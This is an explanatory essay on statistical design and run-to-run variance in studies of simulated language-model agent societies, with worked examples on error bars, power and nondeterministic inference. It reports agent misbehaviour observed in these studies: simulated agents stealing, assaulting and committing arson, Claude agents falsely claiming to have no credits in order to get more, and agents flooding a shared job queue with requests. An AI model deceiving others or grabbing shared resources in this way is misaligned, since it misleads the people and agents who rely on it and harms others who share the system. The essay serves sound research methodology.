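# Run-to-run variance and statistical design in studies of simulated AI agent societies

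## What a run is and why it counts as one observation

A simulated agent society is a population of language-model agents that interact in a shared environment and are studied as a group. The agents may trade, vote, write software together or rob each other over simulated days or weeks. Such simulations began as demonstrations of lifelike behaviour and are now used in AI safety research, because some failures appear only when many agents interact. Two simulations that begin from the same state can end very differently, one with a functioning town and the other with most of its agents dead. Anyone who claims that a rule or a model makes a society safer therefore has to separate its effect from chance. This requires a statistical design that specifies how many times to repeat the simulation and what to count, and an understanding of how much that number of repetitions can show.

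### Agents, tools and a shared world

Each agent is built on a large language model, a program that takes a text (the prompt) and continues it one token, or word fragment, at a time. A model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Software turns it into an agent by assembling a new prompt each time the agent's turn comes, sending it to the model and carrying out whatever action the reply names. The prompt usually contains a profile (name, occupation, aims), the state of the surroundings, some records from the agent's memory and a list of tools, which are actions the software can execute, such as walking to the library, sending a message or transferring money.

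CoordX World, which Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built for *Guardrails Between Agents*, is a town of 25 places where ten agents live. Every living agent takes one turn per game hour and has 39 tools available. Each agent has credits and energy, which drains from 100 to zero in six game hours. A recharge costs one credit, a work shift earns credits, and an agent that stays at zero energy for ten game hours dies. Four of the tools are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and burning buildings. (Words like "steal" refer only to tool calls of that name, not to intent.) A program called the world engine executes the calls and keeps the accounts. The town is a reduced copy of the one that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) present in *Emergence World*, where agents have more than 120 tools and three separate memories: a log of events, a diary and a record of their relations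 with each other agent.

### One turn, step by step

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) traces what happens inside a turn in unusual detail. In one example, it is 4:56 in the afternoon in the town of Smallville. The agent John Lin has come home early, and his son Eddy, another agent and a music student, is walking in the garden.

1. The server that runs the town writes whatever lies within John's visual range into John's memory stream, a dated list of plain-language records. One new record states that John saw Eddy taking a short walk.
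2. The software scores the records in the stream on three things: how recently the agent last used them, how important the model rated them on a scale of 1 to 10 when they were new, and how close they are in meaning to the present situation. It adds the three scores and passes on the top records. In this case they include the facts that Eddy is composing a piece for class and likes to walk while thinking about music.
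3. A prompt with this material asks the model whether John should react. The model proposes that John ask about the composition.
4. A further call to the model produces the actual question, addressed to Eddy.

John's question now goes into Eddy's prompt, next to records from Eddy's memory, and the model answers that the walks have been helping. The answer goes into John's next prompt, and so on until one side ends the conversation. What the agents say can also spread beyond the conversation. One morning Eddy tells John that the composition is a lot of fun. Mei, John's wife, later asks John about their son, and John passes the remark on, so Eddy's output reaches Mei even though she and Eddy haven't spoken.

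Agents can also affect each other without speaking. In CoordX World, when one agent steals a credit from another, the victim can no longer spend it on a recharge. The victim has a lower balance at its next turn, and the model may then choose a work shift when it would otherwise have voted at the town hall. Each turn changes the material the software uses to build later prompts, for the agent that acted and for the others.

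### Where the method came from and what safety researchers want from it

Researchers were simulating societies from the bottom up before language models existed. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to agent-based modelling and to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which simple rules for individuals produced segregated neighbourhoods. Park and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a language model. They gave each of 25 agents a one-paragraph biography, gave one of them, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and ran the simulation for two game days. By the end, 13 agents knew of the party and five of the twelve invited had turned up. The simulation took several days and cost thousands of dollars. To test which parts of their software made the agents believable, the researchers switched parts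 off and interviewed the agents again, always with the memories from the one full simulation. Even in this founding study, they designed the experiment to avoid run-to-run variance, explaining that re-simulating for each version would "cause the simulations to diverge into different states".

Safety researchers took up the method because ordinary tests leave out much of how agents are deployed. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), most safety evaluations assume one user, one prompt and one response, whereas deployed agents persist, accumulate memories and work alongside other agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system once they exchange messages. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives a more everyday example, a population that generates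 a cascade of false belief even though no agent in it would spread misinformation independently.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an actual case in which agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that polled the queue 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent polling this way would probably have caused minor problems at worst.

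Wu and colleagues argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona", with less variety than real people, so conclusions drawn from simulated societies may not carry over to human ones. I think this seriously limits the use of these simulations for social science. It matters much less when researchers are studying the agents themselves, because the agents' sameness is then part of what they need to observe.

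### Run, condition, seed and temperature

A *run* is one execution of the simulation from its starting state to its end. A *macro-outcome* is a result measured for the whole society in that run. Macro-outcomes in CoordX World include the number of crimes, the number of agents alive at the end, and collapse, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues define as fewer than five survivors out of ten.

A *condition* is a set of runs that share every setting the experimenter controls. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, 69 employees each had an agent that bought and sold belongings for them in an online market, and the company ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used the model Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The study therefore had two conditions with two runs each. Anthropic said it repeated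 each condition to make it less likely that differences between them were due to chance.

A run has at least two sources of randomness. The first is the simulation program, which makes random choices. In *Project Deal*, for example, software picked the agents in random order. A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's pseudo-random choices, so the same seed gives the same sequence of picks. The second source is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. The *temperature* controls how randomly the model picks among them. A token that is three times as likely as another at temperature 1 is nine times as likely at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

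A seed fixes a model's outputs only if the server that hosts the model is also deterministic, and commercial servers generally are not. Hyland-Wood and colleagues state that their seeds fixed the world engine's random choices, but that the same seed did not reproduce a run. In their first study, three runs of the baseline condition, in which the engine enforced no rules, ended with 0 to 33 crimes and two to seven survivors.

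### The statistics, with ten invented runs

This kind of noise also appears in simpler tests that don't involve a society. *evalci* (2026) points out that when a model samples its answers, its scores on two evaluations can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. The tools for handling this noise are old, and a small invented example covers the ones that matter.

Suppose a researcher runs a ten-agent town five times and counts the thefts in each run: 6, 18, 20, 22 and 34. The researcher then introduces a fine for theft, runs the town five more times, and counts 0, 4, 8, 12 and 26.

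The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of runs, here 20 without the fine and 10 with it.

The *standard deviation* measures how far runs typically lie from their mean. Take each run's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

For the first five runs, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 400. Dividing by 4 gives a between-run variance of 100, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 10. The second five runs happen to have the same standard deviation.

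The *standard error* measures how precisely the study has estimated the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so 10/√5, or about 4.5 thefts. People often confuse the two, but only the standard error shrinks as runs are added. The standard deviation stays roughly the same because more runs do not make the town less erratic. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

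A *confidence interval* is a range around the sample mean, calculated from the standard error. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true mean. With five runs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the sample mean, which gives roughly 8 to 32 thefts for the town without the fine. The multiplier falls towards 1.96 as the number of runs increases. Many papers draw error bars of just one standard error, and readers tend to overestimate the confidence level these represent. With three observations, such a bar is only a 58% interval, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*.

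An *effect size* states how large a difference is. Runs with the fine averaged 10 fewer thefts. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect of 1, which is conventionally considered large. It means that the difference between the conditions is about as large as a run's typical distance from its condition's mean. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 more thefts to 25 fewer, so these ten runs don't settle whether the fine helps, even though the average halved.

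*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the fine really does lower thefts by one standard deviation, a study with five runs per condition will detect it, at the customary 5% significance level, about 29% of the time. Roughly seven such studies in ten would miss it. (These calculations assume that outcomes scatter in something like a bell curve. Societies that either thrive or collapse do not, and they need other methods.)

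### Ten agents, one history

Each of those invented towns had ten agents, but each condition still has five observations rather than 50. Dividing by √n to get the standard error is valid only if the observations are independent, meaning that one agent's departure from the average carries no information about another's. Agents in the same run are not independent. Statisticians call the mistake of treating them as independent pseudoreplication, and here it would make the standard error look far smaller.

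In Smallville, twelve agents besides Isabella heard about the party, and every route by which the news reached them starts with her. If the model had produced a few different lines for Isabella on the first morning, many of the twelve might have heard nothing, all for the same reason. The count of 13 agents out of 25 is therefore one measurement of how far news spread in one run. In CoordX World, a single agent called Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes in the second study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, so a town's total also depended heavily on what that agent did and whom it met.

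A run with a thousand agents may give a more detailed picture of one history, but it still gives only one value for each macro-outcome. The same chance events affect all the agents in a run, so together they count as one observation of a society. A second observation requires another run. With only one run, the spread between runs cannot be calculated, because n − 1 in the formula for the standard deviation is zero.

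## How many runs published studies rest on

The number of runs behind a published result can be hard to find. Emergence World, the town that CoordX World copies on a smaller scale, is an example. Akkil and colleagues set up five worlds of ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. Every world had the same places, roles, rules, tools, starting resources, weather and news, and only the language model differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each drove all ten agents in one world, and the fifth world mixed the four models. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but nothing enforced them. Agents died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them.

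The outcomes ranged from full survival to extinction. In the Claude world, all ten agents survived and none committed a crime. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. In the Grok world, all ten agents died within four days, amid assaults and arson. The GPT-5-mini world also died out, but with very little crime and no votes. All ten Gemini agents survived, though their crime count rose steadily until the last day, and the mixed world ended with three survivors. Although the Claude world had no crime, it had the most confirmed deceptions when the researchers compared what agents had told each other with the record of credits. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have no credits left and asked for one while its account still held some.

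### "Several" runs, one of them shown

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied between runs but each world's overall behaviour was consistent. In their account of the experiment, they give neither the number of runs nor the range of any result. Their figures all show one "representative run" per world, and the researchers don't explain how they chose it. They released logs only for those runs, so nobody outside the team can calculate how much the runs differed.

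The missing number of runs affects how much a reader can conclude, even if the Grok world died out every time. If the true chance of extinction were only 37%, three runs would all end in extinction about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). For ten runs to all end in extinction that often, the true chance would have to be about 74%. "Consistent" is also vague. In their results table, the researchers describe the mixed world's government as "fragile" and its violence as "medium", and a run with one survivor and a run with six could both fit that description.

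The researchers acknowledge this in their limitations. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and they ask readers to treat the findings as illustrations and not draw causal conclusions about the models. Elsewhere they make stronger claims. In the abstract, they write that identical roles and starting conditions "produced radically different outcomes", without mentioning repeat runs. In defining their crime measure, they state that a high count under identical rules is attributable to the model and not to the environment, but one count per model cannot establish that. They also conclude that outcomes cluster around a few end states instead of spreading along a continuum, yet their table describes each of the five worlds differently. Testing whether outcomes cluster would take many runs, with the result of each one reported.

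In September 2026 Live Science covered the study for a general audience in *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Near the top, the article says the researchers think the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The researchers had said in their limitations that they were not making causal claims of this kind about the models. Even the five runs reported don't fit the headline very well, since the GPT-5-mini world died out with no crime wave and everyone survived the crime wave in the Gemini world.

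The difference between the Claude and Grok worlds is probably too large to be due to chance, provided that several runs of each really did agree. The evidence for the finer results is much weaker. For example, the two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three crimes, while agents in the all-Claude world committed none. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. That may be true, but two agents who committed three crimes in one run could easily have committed none in the next.

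### The rebuilt town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to experiment on the same town, but the company behind it, Emergence AI, had not made the software public. The researchers asked for it on 30 October 2026 and had received no answer when they finished their paper a month later. They therefore re-implemented the simulation from the prompts, agent profiles, constitution and logs that the original team had released. The Grok model that had driven the original's most violent collapse was no longer available, so they used a newer Grok model. To save money, they cut each run to two or three game days and made the time-based rules five times faster.

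The researchers carried out 79 main runs in four studies, plus 16 pilot runs, with three to five main runs per condition. They published all of them, including two that stopped early at a spending limit. Before each study, they put their hypotheses, conditions and seeds on record, which makes it harder to drop a run with unwelcome results.

One research team, explaining why it repeated its runs, writes that Emergence AI ran one world per model, five runs in all. Emergence AI's own paper instead reports several runs of each configuration, and Emergence AI is the better authority on what it did. But only five runs are public, so everyone else has evidence from only those five.

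The rebuilt town turned out violent, like the original Grok world. This is weak confirmation of the original result, and not independent evidence that Grok agents are violent, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted their town until it behaved that way. In the first two pilot runs every agent died for lack of energy, so they added paid work shifts to keep starvation from deciding the outcome. For the second study they introduced a reward for crime. They had decided in advance to use the lowest of three reward levels that produced at least ten crimes per game day, which turned out to be the highest of the three. The team recognises the problem, calls its work a re-implementation and not a replication, and limits its conclusions to comparisons inside its own town.

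The rebuilt town independently shows how far runs of the same condition can differ. The three baseline runs of the first study had 0 to 33 crimes, and the published averages and ranges are enough to reconstruct each run. In the town with 33 crimes, seven of the ten agents survived. The other two towns had at most four crimes each, and both collapsed, leaving two and three survivors. Across this study, agents died because they stopped recharging, often while they still had credits to pay for it.

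These three runs average about 12 crimes and four survivors, but none of them resembled that average. The standard deviation of the crime count is 18, larger than the mean. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from −32 to 57 crimes. A negative number of crimes is impossible, which suggests that a bell curve describes these towns poorly. Three runs are enough to show that the variance is large, but far too few to estimate the average.

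Five runs per condition were also too few to settle a comparison in the fourth study. In one condition the software blocked every attempted crime, and the researchers counted the attempts. One run had 93 and the other four had between 4 and 14, so a single run supplied 72% of the condition's total of 129. A comparable condition had 88 blocked attempts across its five runs, or almost 18 per run. With the extreme run included, agents in the first condition appear to have attempted more crimes (about 26 per run). Without it, they average nine per run, fewer than in the comparable condition.

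### Counts from other studies

Other researchers have used anything from one run to several hundred. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a small economy of five agents that lose energy with every token they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies one framework to seven case studies, from classic models of segregation to forecasts of consumer confidence. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) simulates a technology forum on Voat, a former Reddit-like site. Anthropic's August 2026 article on multi-agent problems includes two tests with small groups of agents. In the first, three copies of a model had to translate the same program into three different languages on the same machine. In the second, four agents had to pool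 what each knew to make the right decision.

| Source | Simulation | Size of one run | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Smallville | 25 agents, two game days | 1 |
| Akkil and colleagues | Emergence World | 10 agents, 15 days | "several", one shown |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | CoordX World | 10 agents, two or three game days | 3 to 5 |
| Anthropic | Project Deal | 69 agents, one market | 2 |
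| Hansen and colleagues | Energy Society | 5 agents, up to 30 rounds | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten classic social models | 40 to 810 agents, 30 to 200 steps | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Opinion on social media | 1,000 users, seven days | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Segregation in Chicago | 19,235 households, 15 steps | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consumer confidence | 250,000 households, 75 months | 1 |
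| Tomašević and colleagues | Technology forum | about 600 users, 30 days | 30 |
| Anthropic | Conflict over a shared program | 3 agents, four hours | 120 |
| Anthropic | Group decision | 4 agents, one discussion | 400 |

The forum simulation is unusual in having more than one run. Tomašević and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg as finding that nearly all studies of this kind report single runs.

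The number of runs generally falls as simulations become larger and longer, so the simulations most like societies tend to have the fewest. The two tests with hundreds of runs involve three or four agents for a few hours at most, and they give precise estimates. When the three copies of the model Mythos 5 competed over the program, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce, with a 95% interval from about 94% to just over 99%. In the same article, Anthropic describes swarms of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game, but gives no count of repeats alongside those results.

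Researchers have used much of their growing capacity to make studies larger and longer. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention Project Sid, which placed up to about 1,000 agents in Minecraft, and the AI Village, in which AI Digest has let agents from several developers pursue real-world goals on the internet for more than a year. Akkil and colleagues compare their platform with Smallville and Project Sid by length of simulation, models, environment, available actions, form of government and mix of agents, but not by number of runs.

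Readers can also mistake a large number of conditions for replication. In GovSim, where agents share a resource that they can exhaust, 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario collapsed, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues. This is good evidence that collapse is common across models and scenarios, but estimating how often one model would collapse in one scenario requires knowing how many times the researchers ran that combination and how consistent the results were.

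### What the repeated runs revealed

Tomašević and colleagues ran their forum simulation 30 times, which let them measure how much the runs varied. The simulated forum averaged 593 opening posts per run, with a 99% confidence interval from 577 to 610, which implies a standard deviation of about 33 posts, or less than 6% of the mean. Thirty separate months of the real forum averaged 569 posts, with an interval from 495 to 642, which implies a standard deviation of about 146. The simulation got the average month roughly right, but real months varied more than four times as much as simulated ones. Part of this difference must come from changes in the real community over time, which the simulation left out. A single run would have given a fair estimate of the average but could not have shown that the simulation varied too little.

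These runs hardly differ compared with the crime counts in CoordX World. Thirty runs may be more than such a forum needs to estimate its average number of posts, and three are certainly too few to estimate the crimes in that town. The number of runs has to be judged against how much they vary, as two results from the Energy Society illustrate.

Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's. They ran each version five times with the same five seeds, which fixed the exam questions on offer. The two largest models tended to run out of energy early. One stayed active for an average of 14.0 rounds under the selfish goal and 19.2 under the shared goal. The other averaged 5.2 and 10.4 rounds, so both gained 5.2. The standard deviations were 9.5 and 2.6 rounds for the first model, but only 1.6 and 1.7 for the second. If each model's ten runs are treated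 as independent, the 95% interval for the first model's gain extends from a loss of about 6 rounds to a gain of 17, while the second's extends from a gain of about 3 to 8. Five runs per version were therefore enough to establish the direction of the effect for the second model but not for the first.

A percentage can obscure how few runs it is based on. In the same study, an agent's "deactivation rate" is the share of runs in which it ran out of energy at least once. One small model had always survived under the selfish goal, but when the researchers removed the agents' memory, its deactivation rate rose to 20%, which is one run out of five.

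Zhang and colleagues also used repeated runs to set a baseline. They tested whether agents with a language model reproduce the results of ten classic simulations whose agents follow fixed rules, and they scored each run from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the average of ten runs of the rule-based version. Runs of the rule-based version scored only 0.911 on average, because they differ from one another by chance. The three language models scored 0.898, 0.900 and 0.885, about a tenth below a perfect score but only one to three hundredths below the rule-based version. The smaller gap could be measured only because the rule-based version was run repeatedly.

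### Attempts to repeat published results

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran published experiments, smaller than a simulated town, with improved designs. They first audited 42 studies in which language-model agents stand in for human groups, but excluded eight because they could not access the frameworks. They judged the other 34 by six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. Agents should have distinct profiles, interact directly and keep memories. Prompts should steer the agents as little as possible and should not reveal what the experiment is about, and researchers should compare the results with data from real societies. Only three studies met all six principles.

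The team then reran five of the experiments:

- In a study of fake news, the original prompt instructed the agents to show confirmation bias. Deleting that instruction lowered the share of agents who believed the news from 56.11% to 32.78%.
- In a study of friendships and enmities among three agents, the original prompt listed who was friends with whom. When agents had to infer this from conversation, the share of "balanced" groups, in which for example the enemy of an enemy is a friend, fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.
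- In a telephone game, 15 agents passed on a message with instructions to be as accurate as possible. Without those instructions the message drifted from the original much faster.
- In a study of herd behaviour, agents followed the majority less often, and in some set-ups not at all, once they had to learn the others' opinions from a discussion.
- In a study of how social networks grow, the new design strengthened the original finding. Agents who chose friends after talking to them produced a network that fitted the expected pattern better than the original did, with an R² (the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for) of 0.93 against 0.56.

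These tests of the experiments' designs show that several results depended on what the prompts told the agents, which is a serious criticism if the aim is to learn about people. They do not show that an exact repeat of the original studies would have given different results. Zhou and colleagues also reworded the prompts slightly to check that the fake-news result did not depend on a few accidental words. Belief in the news shifted a little overall, but the gap between the original and the corrected version remained in every wording.

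None of the six principles concerns the number of runs, so readers have to check that separately from a study's design. Smallville is one of the three studies that met all six, and it rests on a single full simulation. The technology forum study has 30 runs but did not meet the principle on memory, because its agents keep none.

### Why the numbers are small

The most obvious reason studies rest on so few runs is cost. One run simulating 19,235 Chicago households took about 275,000 calls to a language model, even though Zhang and colleagues had grouped the households into 241 types to save calls. They write that replicating their forecasts "exceeds a typical research budget". The earlier Smallville simulation cost thousands of dollars for two game days.

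Smaller societies have become much cheaper to simulate. One run by Hyland-Wood and colleagues reached its $10 spending limit after 43 game hours. At that rate, ten agents could run for 15 days for about $84, and 30 such runs would cost around $2,500. A different model, longer prompts or more tools could multiply the cost, but for a town of ten agents, money is no longer a convincing reason to stop at one run. Time may be a greater obstacle. Emergence World's clock follows New York time, so each run takes 15 real days and repeats are practical only in parallel.

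The number of runs also depends partly on access to models. Tomašević and colleagues and Hansen and colleagues ran open models on local computers, where an extra run requires little more than electricity and time. Anthropic, which ran hundreds of episodes, was testing its own models. Researchers who rent a model pay for every token and can lose access to it. The Grok model used in Emergence World became unavailable within months of the paper's publication. Akkil and colleagues anticipated this problem and promised to name the closest successor whenever a model is retired. Researchers can run a related experiment on a successor, but those runs belong to a new condition and cannot be added to the old ones.

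Closed software has a similar effect, because only the original team can add runs. The eight studies that dropped out of the PIMMUR audit make up almost a fifth of its sample. Rebuilding a simulation introduces new differences, as the tuning of CoordX World did, so a disagreement between the original and the rebuilt version may come from chance, the model or the reconstruction.

### The trouble with a representative run

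A single run makes a good story because it has characters and a sequence of events, which a table of averages lacks. In the Emergence World paper, for example, a Claude agent publishes a statistical analysis of the town's violence and builds a monument to the dead. One run is enough to show that this can happen, but readers go wrong when they assume that it usually does.

The baseline runs of CoordX World show how much it can matter which run a paper displays. If Hyland-Wood and colleagues had displayed only the first, readers would have seen a violent town in which most agents survived. Either of the others would have shown a fairly peaceful town in which most agents died. Someone studying crime and someone studying survival could each, in good faith, have picked a different run as typical and reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous the town was.

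The choice of which run to show can also be biased unintentionally, since striking runs are more interesting to write about. Suppose a society dies out in one run out of five on average, and a team runs it five times. The chance of at least one extinction is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If every such team shows its most dramatic run, about two-thirds of their papers will feature an extinction, even though only a fifth of runs end in one.

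Selection can also happen before the final runs. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, researchers inspect the results, replace parts of the simulation and decide which version to report. They acknowledge that they present only the version they finally accepted. Some of the changes surely corrected real faults. But when results vary by chance, a researcher who keeps adjusting the simulation until they look right will sometimes stop at a lucky run, and the published results will then look better than those from a new run of the same version would.

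Reporting only one run also makes it harder for other teams to plan their studies. To test whether a new rule reduces crime, a team needs to know how much crime varies between runs without the rule, because that determines how many runs to do. A list of every run's final results would be enough for this, even without the full logs, and would fit on half a page.

Showing a chosen run does no harm when readers know how it was chosen and can see the rest. Tomašević and colleagues disclose that they illustrate the language of their simulated forum with the run whose comments came closest to real ones. Its similarity score was 0.598, against an average of 0.573 over all 30 runs. Although this choice favors the simulation, they use the run to show that the simulated comments still form separate clusters at the edge of the cloud of real ones.

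## Why identical runs come apart

The three baseline runs of CoordX World had the same agents, rules and prompts, yet one produced 33 crimes and the other two produced at most four each. Differences like this start with small changes, such as a model picking another word or a server rounding a number differently. These changes can grow because the simulation builds its later prompts on the results. Some of the causes are easy to remove, but others are beyond the control of anyone who rents a model from a company.

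### Picking a token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step of a customer-service agent. The agent has four possible next tokens, each naming an action, and the model gives each one a raw score: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The software converts the scores z into probabilities p at temperature T:

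pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature 1, this gives a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating, 14% of asking and 2% of denying. The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the look-up, one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects the escalation, and higher numbers select asking or denying. Two runs that reach this step with identical prompts but draw independently will take different actions 53% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a look-up rises to 87%, and the runs differ 24% of the time.

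Many real choices are more lopsided than this one, but a run includes a great many of them. The agents of CoordX World take up to 480 turns in two game days. Even if two runs had a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each turn, the chance that they would match on all 480 turns would be 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or less than 1%.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but it can also change how well the agents work. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one coding model solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 only to make a simulated town less noisy may therefore also change how its agents behave.

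### Rounding on a shared server

Even at temperature 0, a rented model can answer the same prompt in different ways. This is because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, while subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores are computed from a very large number of such sums.

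The main cause is batching. A server handles requests from many customers together, and the batch size varies with traffic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, showed that this matters more than a common earlier explanation, which was that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order.

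Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the processor uses different routines for different batch sizes, because the fastest way to do the arithmetic depends on the amount of it. For a small batch, a routine may split a long sum into parts, add them up in parallel and combine the subtotals. For a larger batch, it may add the terms straight through. The last digits of an agent's scores can therefore depend on how many other users sent requests at the same moment.

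A change in the last digits usually has no visible effect, because it alters the choice at temperature 0 only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. Gond and colleagues measured how often this happens. They sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server batched them, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions, because the model was continuing a different text.

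This may be a minor nuisance for a chatbot that answers one question. But a town of agents generates many thousands of tokens and feeds them back into later prompts, so it will almost certainly encounter some near-ties.

The problem also exists above temperature 0, where *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities. In the customer-service example, a draw just below 0.637 selects the look-up, but if rounding lowers that boundary slightly, to below the draw, the same draw selects the escalation. This is one way two runs can diverge even when the server accepts a sampling seed.

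As a remedy, He's team also wrote routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical outputs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. The slowdown can affect other users too. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server was handling eleven requests, and when one of them required a deterministic answer, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

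Engineers have since looked for faster methods. Gond and colleagues built a system that generates text at full speed, rechecks it in short blocks with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any block that fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to keep their shape constant, because most routines then give a token the same result. It also notes that outputs from the standard versions of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, can still depend on the batch.

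Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can therefore make their runs deterministic if they accept a slower simulation. They also have to keep the same hardware, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. Researchers who rent a model generally can't control the hardware or choose deterministic settings.

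### Timing, turn order and live inputs

The software around the model can also cause identical runs to diverge. Requests sometimes time out, and replies sometimes arrive in a form the software cannot read. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the program may then retry, use a fallback or skip the action, and that each of these leads the agent through a different sequence of steps.

Response speed matters most when agents act as soon as their replies arrive. If two agents both try to take the last credit from a shared fund, the one whose reply arrives first gets it, and that may depend on how busy the server was. A simulation can avoid such races by collecting every reply before it carries out any action, then applying the actions in a fixed or seeded order. The drawback is that each round takes as long as its slowest reply. A fixed order also lets the same agents act first every time, so a seeded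 shuffle is usually fairer.

Order can also vary because some programming languages can list the members of a collection in a different sequence each time a program starts. If a simulation goes through its groups of agents in that sequence, who speaks first will change from run to run, even though nobody intended it.

Outside inputs can also differ between runs. A repeat of Emergence World one month later would get the same weather and news as the published runs only if the software replayed a recording. The same applies to web pages, databases and anything else an agent can look up. If a news story reaches agents in one run but not another, the two runs no longer share every setting and, strictly speaking, do not belong to the same condition.

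### What a seed fixes

A fixed random seed usually covers only part of the program, so runs can still differ. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It simulates a village of 18 agents, with two families of six and six agents without kin, who divide up work over 30 rounds. In each round the program groups the agents into communities, using the scores from 1 to 5 that they give each other for trust and closeness.

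The paper's appendix lists two things that receive the global seed of 42: the algorithm that finds the communities and the Python routine that shuffles the agents' skills. The researchers also sort the communities after finding them, which removes the accidental ordering described above. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, samples at temperature 0.7 and is not on the list.

After the first round, this gap also affects the seeded parts. The program links two agents with a probability of 0.1 × (s − 1) plus a random amount of up to 0.3, where s is the average of their scores for each other. Suppose two agents score each other 3 and the random amount is 0.06, so the probability of a link is 0.26. In another run with the same random numbers, the model returns a 4 for one of the two scores, which raises the average to 3.5 and the probability to 0.31. If the program then draws 0.28 in both runs, the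 agents are linked in the second run but not in the first.

Ji and colleagues ran each condition five times with what they call independent random seeds, but it is unclear how this fits with a global seed of 42. If the program drew new preferences for the agents in each run, the five runs show how much villages with different inhabitants vary. Otherwise, they show only the variation that arises after the simulation starts.

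A seed can also fail to keep the program's own choices the same across runs. It fixes the sequence of numbers but not which decision uses each one. If an agent dies in only one run, the program may need one fewer draw in the next round, and every number after that goes to a different decision.

The following table applies the distinctions that Hydari and Iqbal draw to a simulated society.

| Cause of difference | Does a seed fix it? | What else helps |
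|---|---|---|
| Random choices in the simulation program | Yes, while the program draws its numbers in the same order | A separate seed for each kind of choice |
| Sampling of tokens | Only if the server accepts a seed and is deterministic | Temperature 0 on a deterministic server |
| Rounding on the server | No | Routines that ignore batch size, and unchanged hardware |
| Timeouts and order of replies | No | Waiting for all replies, then applying a set order |
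| News, web pages and other live inputs | No | Recorded copies |

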